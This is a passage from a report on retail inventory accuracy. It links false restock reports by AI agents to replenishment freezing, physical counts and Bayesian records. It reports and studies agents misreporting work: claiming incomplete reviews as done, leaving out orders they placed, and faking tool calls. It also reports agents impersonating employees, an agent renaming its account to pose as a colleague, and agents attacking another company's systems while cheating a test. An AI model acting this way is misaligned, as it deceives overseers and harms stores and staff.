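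Other errors came from poor judgment. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would likely explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of both incidents. One of the vending machine agents offered a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Anthropic recounts that employees talked the Project Vend agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Comparing records with stock would not catch any of these mistakes, because the records could still be correct, as a record of 120 eggs in the café would have been.

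Mona also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under the names of two Andon Labs employees. Those emails were deceptive about who wrote them, not about whether a task was finished.

These accounts don't show how often agents make false reports, because the operators chose which incidents to publish and don't say how many true reports the agents made in the same period. People at the companies with vending machines also tried to trick the agents, often several times a day, which ordinary shoppers would not do. But Andon Labs may have missed some false reports, because the other AI models it uses to watch the agents see only short extracts and often can't verify whether an agent is telling the truth.

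### Actions that no report mentions

Agents can also do things they don't report. Suppose a manager asks an agent to compare battery suppliers. The agent fills in a form on one supplier's website, which places an order for 50 packs, and then tells the manager only that it compared prices.

The agent placed a real order but left it out of its report, which makes the order an unrecorded action. Even if a log of tool calls contains the order, the manager may not learn of it until the packs or the invoice arrive. Checking the agent's claims can't reveal such an action, because the agent made no claim about it. Someone has to start from evidence of what happened outside the agent, such as the web requests that left its computer, and look for each event in the agent's reports. In a store, a delivery or card payment that matches no reported order would also suggest an unrecorded action.

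### From test results to a rate in a store

The percentages from these tests don't measure how often an agent in a store would report a restock that didn't happen. Guo and colleagues put an obstacle in every task, so their rates are percentages of failed tasks. In OverclaimBench, agents left the job incomplete in two thirds of runs, whereas most restocks presumably succeed.

The effect of this difference is easy to calculate. Let *f* be the share of restocks that fail and *c* the share of those failures that the agent reports as successes. If the agent also reports every real success, then:

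share of success claims that are false = *fc* / (1 − *f* + *fc*)

If *c* is 53%, the share of incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench that ended in a false claim, then the share of success claims that are false depends on how often attempts fail. It is 53% when 68% of attempts fail, as in that test, 12% when 20% fail, and about 1% when 2% fail. The agent misreports failures at the same rate in all three cases, but in the last one almost all of its success claims are true because it rarely fails. An agent that handled 20 restocks a day with a 2% failure rate would still file a false report about once every five days.

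The value of *c* in a store is also uncertain. It might be lower than in the tests if the worker due to bring the goods tells the agent that something went wrong, or higher if nobody tells the agent anything. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Smyth and colleagues point out that the rates they reported would be too low if agents overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching.

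Smyth and colleagues cite a study by Tang and others (2026) of 20,574 sessions in which people used coding agents for ordinary work. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior, but this figure doesn't show what share of all the agents' reports were false.

### Causes with a counterpart in retail

Several causes of false reports by agents resemble the causes of inventory errors in retail. An agent that treats a booking confirmation as proof of delivery makes the same mistake as a clerk who accepts a delivery note without opening the box. The agents that used a similar file in place of the one they couldn't read made an error like the wrong label that records chicken soup as beef. The orders that Mona placed and forgot are like yogurts that an employee throws out without writing them off, except that the forgotten orders leave the record too low and the discarded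 yogurts leave it too high.

Theft and spoilage have no such counterpart, but they continue regardless of what the agent does, so a falsely reported restock adds to the error they have already caused.

Errors also persist in agents much as they do in inventory records. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied transcripts of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. They had an AI model read each transcript in full and locate the first error that led to the failure. This error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

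Wang and colleagues describe one run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. Instead of looking Turner up, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and, falsely believing that Turner had received it, reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The renamed account is a small example of the opposite problem, because that change remained in the system after the run ended.

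### Causes that are new

Invented results differ from the causes Kang and Gershwin list. A double scan or an unopened box begins with real goods, which limits the size of the error to some extent. An invented restock needs no goods, so the error can be as large as any number the agent treats as plausible. People can also sign for a delivery that never came, but the store studies don't measure how often they do.

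A false report may come from the software surrounding the model rather than the model itself. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A user who saw only the answer could not have known this.

**Training that rewards apparent success** is another possible cause. Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever earns a high score. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false report scores as well as a true one and better than an honest admission of failure, so the model learns to produce convincing reports. Smyth and colleagues also suggest an explanation in which the grader makes no mistakes. If training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports,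 training never teaches it to prioritize doing the work over claiming to have done it. False reports appear only later, when the work is tedious and claiming to have done it is still easy.

Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation. There is some evidence for the first, since OpenAI has blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company reported reducing the problem by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs and were misleading in 93.6% of them. In both the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews, so improving general capability may not solve the problem by itself.

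Cashiers who are rewarded for speed and scan one can twice are a partial counterpart in retail. But a cashier gains nothing from the wrong record, whereas a trained agent may have earned its rewards because someone believed its report. The same pressure can lead an agent to fake entries in its log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

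**One model's error can appear in every store that uses it.** Agents that run on the same model tend to fail in the same way in the same situation, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out than those of different cashiers. In Guo and colleagues' test, the model Kimi-k2 failed to report a broken reading tool in 97.5% of runs, while GPT-5 reported a nonexistent document in all of them. If a chain's delivery-tracking tool broke down, agents that failed as Kimi-k2 did could file false reports in almost every store on the same day, all of them making the record too high. A sample from a few stores would then reveal less about how often such days occur than its number of records suggests. But once someone has found the cause in one store, the chain can correct it in all the others at once.

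## Why a false record can prevent its own correction

When an inventory record is too high, reordering software orders the next delivery late or not at all. Recording a restock that never happened can therefore stop the deliveries that would have refilled the shelf.

### How automatic reordering works

Kang and Gershwin study a common reordering rule called the (*Q*, *R*) policy. When the recorded stock plus the quantity already on order falls to the reorder point *R* or below, the software orders a fixed quantity *Q*, which arrives after the lead time *L*. If customers want *w* units a day, they will want about *wL* units before the delivery arrives, so *R* has to be at least that high. The rest of *R* is safety stock, a buffer against unusually busy days.

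The simulation covered one year at a store with one product. Suppose the product is packs of batteries. Customers want 10 packs a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the store loses a sale whenever a customer finds the shelf empty. A delivery of 50 packs takes three days, so customers want about 30 packs while the store waits. The store therefore reorders when stock falls to 41 packs, which leaves 11 as safety stock. As long as nothing went missing, it failed to meet only 0.5% of demand.

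Kang and Gershwin then let packs disappear at random without changing the record, and ran the simulation 500 times for each rate of loss. When losses averaged 1% of demand, or one pack every ten days, 17% of demand went unmet. At 2.4%, more than half went unmet. Over a year, 1% of demand is about 36 packs and 17% is about 620, so the store lost roughly 17 sales for every pack that disappeared.

### From a small error to no orders at all

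Missing packs do so much damage because they delay every later order. When the record reaches 41, a shelf missing 11 packs holds only 30, just enough to last until the delivery. Each further loss makes the shelf run out a little earlier.

Once the shelf is empty, the record equals the number of missing packs. If that number is above 41, the record can never fall to the reorder point and the software stops ordering, which is called replenishment freezing. Only deliveries and sales change the record, and now there are neither, so it stays wrong until someone intervenes.

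Kang and Gershwin also worked out when the first stockout occurs if demand and losses are perfectly steady. With *v* for the number of packs lost per day, their approximation is:

first stockout ≈ (*R* − *wL*)/*v* + *Q*/(*w* + *v*)

The first term is how long losses take to use up the safety stock, and the second is how long one more delivery lasts. At 1% loss, *v* is 0.1, which gives 11/0.1 + 50/10.1, or about 115 days. Their exact calculation, which counts whole delivery cycles, gives the same result.

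They have a similar approximation for the day on which ordering freezes:

freeze ≈ first stockout + *L*(*w*/*v* + ½) + *wL*²(*w* + *v*)/(2*vQ*)

This gives day 507 at 1% loss, which is after the end of the simulated year. It gives day 216 at 2.4%, so the store sells nothing for the last five months. That fits the simulation, in which freezing first appeared at loss rates slightly above 1%.

The formulas are less accurate for the shortages that come before a freeze. At 2.4% loss they put unmet demand at 52%, in line with the simulation, but at 1% they give only 12%, compared with 17% in the simulation. This is probably because the simulated store checks its record once a day. By the time it checks, the record has often fallen several packs below 41, so part of the safety stock is already gone. Allowing for this raises the estimate to about 16%, and it also means the simulated store would usually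 run short well before day 115.

Stores with faster deliveries do worse because they need less safety stock and a lower reorder point, so fewer packs have to disappear before ordering stops. Kang and Gershwin adjusted the reorder point *R* for each lead time so that the store would again fail to meet only 0.5% of demand if nothing went missing. At 1% loss, ordering then froze on day 349 on average with a two-day lead time, day 225 with a one-day lead time and day 95 with immediate delivery. With immediate delivery, about three quarters of the year's demand went unmet, and no short stockouts occurred beforehand as a warning, because each order refilled the shelf at once until the software stopped ordering.

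### What one false restock does

The agent in the battery example recorded 50 packs that never arrived, so the record showed 60 packs when the shelf held 10. In Kang and Gershwin's model, the store sells those 10 packs within a day, and the record falls to 50. Since 50 is above the reorder point of 41, the software orders nothing. With nothing left to sell, the record stays at 50 and the store loses 10 sales a day. After five days without stock, it has lost 50 sales, equal to the number of missing packs. If the false restock replaces the first delivery of the year and nobody counts the batteries until the year ends, about 98% of the year's demand goes unmet.

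In general, ordering freezes when the quantity recorded but absent is greater than *R*. Theft can also cause this, but at a loss of one pack every ten days, it takes more than a year for over 41 packs to disappear. A single false restock entry can exceed *R* immediately.

Smaller false restocks cause shortages but not a freeze. The table shows the effect of a lasting error, assuming steady demand and no other losses.

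| Packs recorded but absent | Packs on the shelf when the software orders | Share of demand unmet |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 31 | 0% |
| 20 | 21 | 15% |
| 30 | 11 | 28% |
| 41 | 0 | 38% |
| 42 or more | It never orders | 100% |

With 20 packs absent, for example, the software orders when 21 are left. Customers want 30 before the delivery arrives, so the store misses nine sales for every 50 it makes. The share of unmet demand grows gradually to 38% at 41 absent packs, then jumps to 100% at 42.

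If an agent falsely records a whole delivery, the missing quantity is *Q*, so one false report freezes ordering whenever *Q* is greater than *R*. Large orders therefore increase this risk, although in the simulation they helped against slow losses by keeping more stock on the shelf. Products with a low reorder point are again the most vulnerable. With immediate delivery and a loss of one pack every ten days, ordering froze on day 95, which implies that about 10 missing packs were enough. A false restock of that size would have had the same effect on the first day.

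Frozen products can also accumulate. If an agent files one false report every five days, as in the earlier estimate, and each report freezes a different product, about 36 products will be frozen after six months without a count.

People may not notice for some time. No delivery brings a worker to the shelf, and anyone who looks up the product sees 50 packs in stock. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Retailers' dirty little secret* describes how Adam Mersereau, who studies retail inventory, phoned a Pottery Barn store to ask about a rug. The clerk checked the computer and told him there were three, but he drove half an hour to the store and found none. Forecasting software could also treat the lack of sales as a lack of demand. If it then lowered the reorder point, the recorded stock would have to fall even further before the next order.

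### Orders that never arrive

An agent can cause a freeze without changing the recorded stock. Suppose it reports ordering 50 packs but never actually places the order. The shelf empties and the record correctly falls to zero, but the software adds the 50 packs supposedly on order. The total is again above 41, so the software doesn't reorder. This error may be easier to find than a false restock, because the order will eventually be overdue. A false receipt closes the order, so nothing appears late.

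Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a related case in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In 440 of their simulated inventory problems, each order was equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods or never. They used a different ordering rule, which orders enough to reach a target after counting the stock on hand and in transit. The rule could not detect lost orders, so it kept counting them as in transit and ordered too little.

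Baek and colleagues scored profit as a share of what the store would earn if it met all demand and had no stock left over. The rule alone scored 0.154. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, scored 0.353 when it placed the orders itself and 0.385 when it also saw the rule's recommendation. When the model supplied only the forecasts and the rule still set the orders, the score was 0.218. Some of the difference may come from the varying delivery times, which the rule also didn't handle. But the researchers describe cases in which the model recognized that an order had been lost and ordered more.

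An AI agent can therefore break a freeze that a fixed rule would leave in place. This was easier in the test than it would be in a store, because the model saw the true stock and demand in every period and its instructions warned that the rule couldn't detect lost orders. In a store, the agent would see 50 packs on hand after a false restock. Even with correct figures, the model didn't always notice the problem. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, one of the three games included lost orders. In that game, the model sometimes followed the rule's recommendation, and participants who had the final decision ordered more than the model advised in the later periods.

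### Frozen products in real stores

Freezing also seems to happen outside simulations. For *Evaluating Count Prioritization Procedures for Improving Inventory Accuracy in Retail Stores*, DeHoratius, Holzapfel and colleagues (2023) had students count about 500 products in each of 10 stores of dm, a German drugstore chain. Depending on the store, 0.4% to 2.0% of these products were out of stock although the record showed some in stock. At a rate of 1%, a store with dm's full range of about 12,500 products would have about 125 such products.

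Some of these products may not have been frozen, because their records may have been low enough to trigger an order. But dm was already looking for such cases. Its stores received a daily list of products to count, including any that had gone unusually long without a sale, and employees walked the aisles to look for empty shelves. A store without these routines might have more such cases.

In *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Model for Inventory Level Estimation in Retail Marketing*, Reyes-Castro and Abad (2016) found products that appeared to have frozen in data from TIA, a grocery chain in Ecuador. They also simulated a product with an order quantity of 20 and a reorder point of 10, which lost one unit in about a quarter of the periods. It usually froze within 60 periods. That fits the general condition, since about 15 units would have disappeared by then if the shelf had never been empty.

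The cost to a whole retailer is less certain. Rekik and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, based on a retailer's data, that estimated the loss from freezing at about 1% of sales, though the researchers who ran it thought the true loss was higher. In their own field experiment, Rekik and colleagues found that a full count raised sales only for products whose records had been too high, as expected if those records had been holding back orders.

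### Five remedies

Kang and Gershwin simulated five ways to limit the damage from undetected losses. The table compares their results at 1% loss with the effect each remedy would have in the same model after the false restock of 50 packs.

| Remedy | Slow losses of 1% | One false restock of 50 packs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra stock (*R* = 73) | 0.5% of demand unmet, but much more stock | Orders continue, with about 12% of demand unmet |
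| Two counts a year | Large improvement | Shelf empty for about three months on average |
| Reset the record after a day without sales | Helps if the reorder point is low | Shelf empty for about four days |
| Subtract the expected loss every day | Large improvement | Shelf empty for about three months, then repeated shortages |
| Automatic identification | Best result | Shelf empty for about three days |

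**Extra stock.** To meet as much demand at 1% loss as it would with no loss, the store has to raise its reorder point from 41 to 73, which adds more than three days' sales to its stock. At 3% loss, it needs a reorder point of 145. A reorder point of 73 would prevent a freeze after one false restock, because a record of 50 would trigger an order. But the shelf would still run out before each delivery, and a second false restock would bring the absent quantity to 100 and stop the orders. The store would also have to carry the extra stock all year for every product it wanted to protect.

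**Periodic counts** correct an error whatever its cause, if the count is right. In the simulation, they work well against theft because the error is still fairly small after six months. After a false restock, however, the shelf can be empty within a day. The next half-yearly count is then three months away on average, and the store loses about 900 sales before then. The simulated counts follow a fixed calendar, whereas Chehrazi (2025), in *Exact Characterization of the Jointly Optimal Restocking and Auditing Policy*, derives the best restocking and counting decisions together for a store that can observe its sales but not its losses.

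Resetting the record is the most effective remedy that needs neither a count nor new equipment, at least for a product that sells this fast. In the model, a day without demand has a probability of less than one in a million, so a day without sales almost certainly means an empty shelf. The software sets the record to zero that evening and orders the next morning, and the delivery arrives three days later. The reset removes the whole error because the shelf really is empty. It does little against slow losses if the reorder point is high, because the shelf is then seldom empty for a whole day. After a false restock larger than *R*, however, the shelf is certain to stay empty, so there is always a day without sales to trigger the reset.

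For slow-selling products, a day without sales is weak evidence that the record is wrong. A product that sells one unit every two days on average has no sales on most days, and resetting its record each time would fill the store with unneeded stock. Kang and Gershwin suggest waiting for several such days in a row, but choosing the number of days takes more careful analysis.

Subtracting the expected loss means lowering the record by 0.1 packs a day, whether or not anything was stolen. The record then keeps falling even without sales, so no freeze is permanent. But after the false restock, the record takes about 90 days to fall from 50 to 41. When the software then orders, the record still includes 41 packs that don't exist, so the shelf soon runs out again.

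This remedy also depends on a good estimate of the loss. When Kang and Gershwin set both the estimated and the true loss at 3% of demand, 2.2% of demand went unmet. Unmet demand rose quickly when the true loss was higher than the estimate, and average stock more than doubled when the true loss was two percentage points lower. An estimate of average theft also doesn't account for a single error of 50 packs.

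**Automatic identification** measures the stock directly, for example with radio tags on the goods and readers in the store. In the simulation, the measurement is perfect and replaces the record at the end of each day. A false restock would therefore stay in the record for less than a day, and the store would then be out of stock for the three days the new delivery takes. In a related doctoral thesis, Kang found that even imperfect measurements greatly improved results when the ordering rule allowed for their errors. The drawback is the cost of the tags, readers and software. The readings must also replace the agent's entry, because software that only stored them beside it would still use the entry of 50 packs and order nothing.

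## Physical counts and what they correct

A count corrects an inventory record only if the count is right. Counters can misjudge a full shelf, overlook goods in the backroom or count while stock is still moving. Companies therefore follow set procedures to keep counts from adding new errors.

### How a count works

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, studied counting at 12 sites run by seven companies, including Boeing, FedEx and 3M, and described their practices in *Best Practices in Achieving Consistent, Accurate Physical Counts of Inventory* (2002). GAO chose companies with a reputation for good inventory management and did not compare them with companies that count badly, so the guide does not show how much each practice helps.

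The first task is to stop goods from moving during the count, or at least to track their movement. Sites that counted everything at once shut down their warehouses. One distribution center kept working, but its software placed a "HOLD" on each product due for counting that day. With certain exceptions, workers could not pick or store that product until a counter released the hold. At the British grocery chain that Rekik and colleagues studied, a contractor first tidies the store and returns misplaced goods to their shelves. It then counts the backroom, the slow-selling areas just before closing, and the rest of the store after hours.

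At 10 of the 12 sites, the counters worked blind, knowing the product and its location but not the recorded quantity. Someone who knows that the record shows 60 packs may glance at the shelf and write down 60. The other two sites showed counters the recorded quantity so that they could resolve differences on the spot. Both sites used full-time counters with no other warehouse duties.

Next, someone recounts any product whose count differs from the record. At one distribution center, the counters entered each result in a handheld scanner, and the software compared it with the record immediately. If the two differed, another person recounted the product within eight hours. If a difference of more than $400 remained, the next shift counted every location in the warehouse that held the product, which can reveal misplaced stock.

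Staff then look for the cause and correct the record. They check past transactions, delivery documents and any movement of goods during the count, and larger corrections need approval from a more senior manager. Most sites finished this work by the end of the following day. Four of them also gave each error a code for its cause, such as a receiving error or a wrong location, so that managers could see which causes recurred. Some sites investigated only differences above a threshold, such as $100 or 3% of the recorded quantity, and simply corrected smaller ones.

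### Full counts, cycle counts and gap scans

A full count covers the whole stock at one time. Cycle counts cover part of the stock each day, week or month, so the business can stay open and find errors throughout the year. One company in GAO's guide, with about 80 facilities, allowed cycle counts only where more than 95% of records were accurate. At first, a facility's cycle counts covered its whole stock four times a year, and getting down to once a year took about six years. If accuracy fell below 95%, the facility had to add a full annual count until accuracy recovered.

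Many companies count some products more often than others. In an ABC schedule, they rank products by value, sales or both, and count the top class most often. An electronics manufacturer in GAO's guide ranked its unfinished goods by value multiplied by turnover and divided them into four classes. The last column below assumes evenly spaced counts and an error that arises at a random time.

| Class | Share of products | Counts per year | Average wait until the next count |
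|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10% | 4 | 1.5 months |
| B | 20% | 3 | 2 months |
| C | 30% | 2 | 3 months |
| D | 40% | 1 | 6 months |

This schedule requires an average of two counts per product per year. With the same amount of work, the company could count every product twice a year, and errors would go undetected for three months on average. Under the ABC schedule, that average is almost four months if errors are equally likely in any product. The company accepts the longer delay to find errors in its most important products sooner. The tradeoff is somewhat better for an agent's false restocks, because products that sell quickly need more restocks, which gives the agent more chances to report one falsely. But even six weeks is a long time for a product to stay frozen, since the store in the battery example would lose about 450 sales in that time.

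Stores can find empty shelves sooner by sending employees through the aisles to look for them, which retailers call a gap scan. A daily gap scan would catch the false restock of batteries soon after the last real pack was sold, but not while some packs remained. It also doesn't find records that show less stock than the store has.

Gap scans can also introduce errors, for instance if an employee sets a record to zero while a case of the product is in the backroom. Rekik, Syntetos and Glock (2019) found signs of this in *Inventory Inaccuracy in Retailing*, a study for ECR, an industry group of retailers and manufacturers. At one chain, records that employees had manually lowered tended to be too low at the next count, and records they had raised tended to be too high. Larger adjustments went with larger errors. Accurate adjustments should not have produced this pattern.

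### Whether sales rise after a count

Rekik and colleagues tested the effect of a full count in two similar convenience stores of the British grocery chain. About six months after a count in both stores, they flipped a coin to decide which one to count again. They then compared sales of 5,657 products that both stores carried, for two months before and two months after the second count.

Sales fell by about 16% in the store without the second count and by about 7% in the store with it. The change in the first store serves as an estimate of what would have happened in the other without the second count. On that basis, the second count raised sales by 11.2%.

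This gain was about 65% larger in the second month than in the first, although the researchers had expected it to fade. They suggest that the count may have disrupted the store at first, or that better-stocked shelves gradually attracted more customers. They followed sales for only two months, so the experiment doesn't show when the gain would disappear.

Sales rose only for products whose records had been too high, so tidying the store did not raise sales by itself. The published estimates imply similar percentage gains for perishable products (about 13%) and other products (about 11%). In money, the gain was about four times as large for perishables, largely because they sell more.

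The equation behind the finding about overstated records does not account for how well the products with those records sold before the count. If they were already better sellers, they would appear to have gained from the count. Rekik and colleagues report that their estimates did not change when they allowed for differences between individual products, which makes this explanation less likely.

A larger limitation is that the experiment had only one store in each group, so something else, such as a new competitor nearby, could have affected one store's sales. Data on thousands of products doesn't solve this problem, because a competitor could affect them all at once. But such an event should also have changed the sales of products with correct records, and those did not change significantly.

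The ECR study is much larger, covering 91 stores of seven European retailers and about 233,000 products. Each retailer counted stock in some stores and left similar stores uncounted, usually for 12 weeks. Afterward, sales in the counted stores were 3.8% to 8.4% higher than in the others, depending on the retailer, averaging 6%.

These figures include any difference in sales between the groups that existed before the count. That could matter, since sales at the two convenience stores in the later experiment differed by 6% beforehand, despite careful matching. But in the ECR study, sales of products with correct records were almost the same in both groups, which suggests the stores were well matched.

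The two studies' findings differ on records that are too low. In the ECR study, correcting them raised sales by 7.9%, compared with 9.9% for records that were too high. Retailers told Rekik and colleagues that surplus stock often sits in the backroom. When the shelf is empty and the record shows zero, an employee orders more of the product instead of looking for it. If this is common, an unrecorded delivery can cost a store sales as well as leave it with too much stock.

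The ECR results also support counting some products more often. After a count, sales of fast-moving products rose by 7.6% and sales of slow-moving ones by 2.2%. Sales of products with the largest errors rose by more than 14%. Some products, mainly those that thieves often target, sold less after their records were corrected, because more stock on the shelf led to more theft.

The studies share three authors and came out of the same ECR project, so they are not independent of each other. Companies that sell counting or tracking services, including RGIS, helped fund ECR's research.

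Oliva, Chuang and Liu (2016) tested a more selective approach at a national US retailer. They sent outside auditors to a store only when its sales data suggested that customers could not find a product. The visits raised sales and reduced empty shelves and record errors. After a transitional period, the program cost a small fraction of what it earned.

Evidence on how often to count is weaker. Chicago Booth describes a retailer whose stores had much smaller errors if they counted twice a year instead of once. Errors had less time to build up in those stores, but they may also have differed from the others in other ways. Ishfaq and Raja (2019), in *Effectiveness of frequent inventory audits in retail stores*, used data on about 7,400 products from a large US retailer to simulate frequent counts. The benefit depended on the kind of errors a product tended to have, how much stock the store held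 and how deliveries worked. They also mention that some retailers, including Macy's, have reported counting up to 24 times a year. Technologies such as radio tags have made such frequent counts more practical.

### How counts create errors

The best-known evidence that counts can do harm is Rinehart's 1960 finding that about 80% of record error came from the correction procedures. According to Schrady's *On Inventory Record Accuracy* (1968), these procedures were the US Army's physical counts, and the other 20% came from the paperwork for goods arriving and leaving. Rinehart put the error remaining after a count at 20% to 25%. Schrady also cites a 1967 Navy report in which a study attributed 55% of error to counting. These figures come from military depots of the 1960s, so the percentages may not apply to a modern store, but the same mistakes are still possible.

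A careless count can make records worse. Suppose a store counts 1,000 products once, gets 5% of them wrong and replaces every record with the new figure. If 100 records were wrong before, the count corrects 95 of them but spoils 45 of the 900 correct ones, which leaves 50 wrong. If only 20 records were wrong before, the same count still leaves 50 wrong. Without recounts, the records end up only as accurate as the counters, however good the records were before. A second blind count of every difference prevents most of this damage, because when the first counter gets a correct record wrong, the second will usually confirm the original figure.

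An accurate count can still create an error if it is entered late. Suppose a worker counts 40 packs of batteries at 10 a.m., when the record also shows 40. By noon the store has sold six, so both the shelf and the record are down to 34. If the worker then enters 40 as the current stock, the record becomes six packs too high. The store can avoid this by comparing the count with the record as it stood at 10 a.m. and entering only the difference, which is zero.

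Deliveries can cause larger errors. If 50 packs reach the shelf before the agent records them, the person counting will find 50 more packs than the record shows and add them to it. When the agent later enters the delivery, the record includes the same 50 packs twice. This overstates the stock as a false restock would, although the delivery was real and the agent's report was true.

Mistakes like these may help explain another result of the ECR study. At one retailer, the researchers corrected the records for toys, pet care, and wine and spirits after a count, then kept counting without correcting them again. Only about 40% of the records were still right after one week, and 24% after five weeks. At the grocery chain, 35% were right after an average of about 150 days. Theft and checkout errors alone seem unlikely to spoil 60% of records in a week, so some of the counts may have been wrong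 or badly timed, though the study did not test this.

### Why corrected errors return

A count corrects the record but not whatever made it wrong. If an agent mistakes booking confirmations for proof of delivery, a count can lower its battery record from 60 packs to the 10 on the shelf, but the agent may record another false restock the next day. *Inventory Discrepancy Inquiries*, from the supply chain association ASCM, notes that companies usually correct a discrepancy but less often look for its cause.

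US military depots kept inaccurate stock records for decades. GAO found that in fiscal years 1965 and 1966, the records for about $10.4 billion of stock needed corrections averaging $2.4 billion a year. GAO's *Physical Inventory Programs of the Army and Navy Can Be Improved* (1978) reports that the two services often did fewer counts than required. In the 1980s, GAO checked 330 items at an Army depot and found that about 56% of the records were wrong. The Army had sometimes changed records without the required count, and its investigations focused on reconciling the figures rather than finding out why they differed.

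Looking for the cause can also take too long. A Navy supply center in Norfolk postponed corrections for an average of 100 days while it investigated, according to a Navy analysis that GAO cites. If a false restock record has stopped reorders of a product, the store receives no new stock during such a delay. The store can avoid this by correcting the record immediately and keeping the old figure, the count and the agent's log for the investigation. Once it knows the cause, it can check other products before their next count, such as everything from a supplier whose confirmations the agent misread.

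### Who should count after an agent

GAO recommends that different people handle the goods, record transactions and approve corrections, so that nobody can both make an error and hide it. An agent that runs a store could do most of these jobs. It might record the delivery, choose who counts the shelf, tell that person to expect 60 packs, receive the result and approve the correction. The count would then provide little independent evidence.

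To make the count independent, software that the agent can't change should choose which products to count and tell the counter where to look, but not what quantity the agent claimed. The result should go directly into the inventory system, because the agent could misreport it if it passed it on. The counter should not be the worker who was supposed to bring the batteries, since that worker has a reason to report 60 packs. It would also help if the agent did not manage the counter. The agent at Andon Market recommended dismissing an employee, so staff there might hesitate to contradict it.

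A small store may not have enough people to separate all these roles. GAO suggests blind counts, closer supervision or counting in pairs as substitutes. A blind count needs no extra staff.

Counting only the products listed in the inventory system can miss goods that an agent ordered but never recorded. To catch unrecorded goods, most of the sites GAO studied also chose items on the floor and looked for them in the records. In a store, this check could reveal a case of gloves that the agent bought from a new supplier and never entered.

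## Choosing which records to check

Counting takes time, so a store that wants to find errors quickly has to guess which records are wrong. Its sales and delivery data can help. If a product that usually sells twice a day hasn't sold for three days, the shelf may be empty even if the record shows units in stock. Software can use such clues to rank products by how likely their records are to be wrong, and employees can count those at the top of the list.

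### A probability for every stock level

An ordinary inventory record gives one number for the stock level. *Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate* (DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage, 2008) replaces that number with a probability for each possible level. In an example from UNC Kenan-Flagler, a record of five units becomes a 50% chance of five, a 20% chance of four and a 30% chance of six. This is called a Bayesian inventory record because it uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities after each observation. Stock levels that made the observation likely become more probable, and the others become less so.

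Each day, the software takes four steps:

1. It adds any recorded delivery to every possible stock level.
2. It compares each level with the day's sales. A store can't sell more than it has, so any level below the number sold gets a probability of zero.
3. It subtracts the sales.
4. It adjusts the probabilities for changes that nobody recorded, such as theft, at a rate estimated from past counts.

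Suppose the number of units customers want each day follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent events, with an average of two. One day the store sells five. An ordinary record would fall from five to zero. The Bayesian record rules out a starting stock of four, leaving five or six. If the store started with five units, it would sell all five whenever customers wanted five or more, which happens on 5.3% of days, but if it started with six, it would sell five only when customers wanted exactly five, which happens on 3.6% of days. After the first three steps, there is a 71% chance that the shelf is empty and a 29% chance that one unit is left.

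Days without sales are informative for the same reason. An empty shelf always produces zero sales, while a stocked shelf produces them only when nobody wants the product. Suppose the chance that a shelf is empty is 5% to begin with, and its state doesn't change during the days in question. If customers want *λ* units a day, then after *n* days without a sale:

chance that the shelf is empty = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × *e*^(−*λn*))

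| Days without a sale | Product selling 2 a day | Product selling 0.1 a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 28.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 74.2% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 6.6% |

After three days without a sale, the faster product's shelf is very likely empty, but there is still almost no evidence about the slower one's. At any sales rate, the chance of an empty shelf reaches 95% once about six expected sales have failed to occur, which takes three days at two sales a day and 59 days at 0.1 sales a day.

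Ordering software can use these probabilities to reorder a product that has probably run out, even if the ordinary record still shows stock. DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage found that this prevents replenishment freezing, and in their simulations it recovered much of the cost of inaccurate records. Their rule for choosing what to count also did significantly better than gap scans for empty shelves.

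The method needs a change before it can detect a false restock. The version that DeHoratius and colleagues later tested at the drugstore chain dm assumes that the store records every delivery correctly. If an agent records 50 packs of batteries that never came, the first step adds 50 to every possible stock level. The only remaining explanation for an empty shelf is a sudden loss of about 50 packs, and a model fitted to ordinary theft would give that a probability near zero. The first step would also have to allow for the possibility that nothing arrived. *Inventory Systems with Record Inaccuracy* (Chehrazi, 2025) comes closer to this with a Bayesian model that separates transaction errors, which change the record, from losses, which change the stock.

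### The field test at dm

DeHoratius and colleagues used the counts at dm to compare nine ways of choosing which products to count. Seven were simple rules, such as counting the products with the lowest recorded stock. The other two kept a probability for each possible stock level, but only one updated them using days with low sales.

The students counted the 500 or so products in each store twice a week for eight weeks in 2017. They counted soon after opening and before the day's delivery, with two students counting each product independently. They left the records uncorrected, so the same errors tended to reappear in later counts. The researchers therefore based the comparison on one count from the third week, after the students had practiced. They ranked the products using only data from before that count, then checked how many errors each ranking would have found.

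About 31% of the records were wrong, compared with 65% in DeHoratius and Raman's earlier study of a US retailer. The share ranged from 19% to 45% across stores. The table shows what a store would have found by counting the top 4% of each list.

| Products counted first | Share of wrong records found | Share of unknown stockouts found |
|---|---:|---:|
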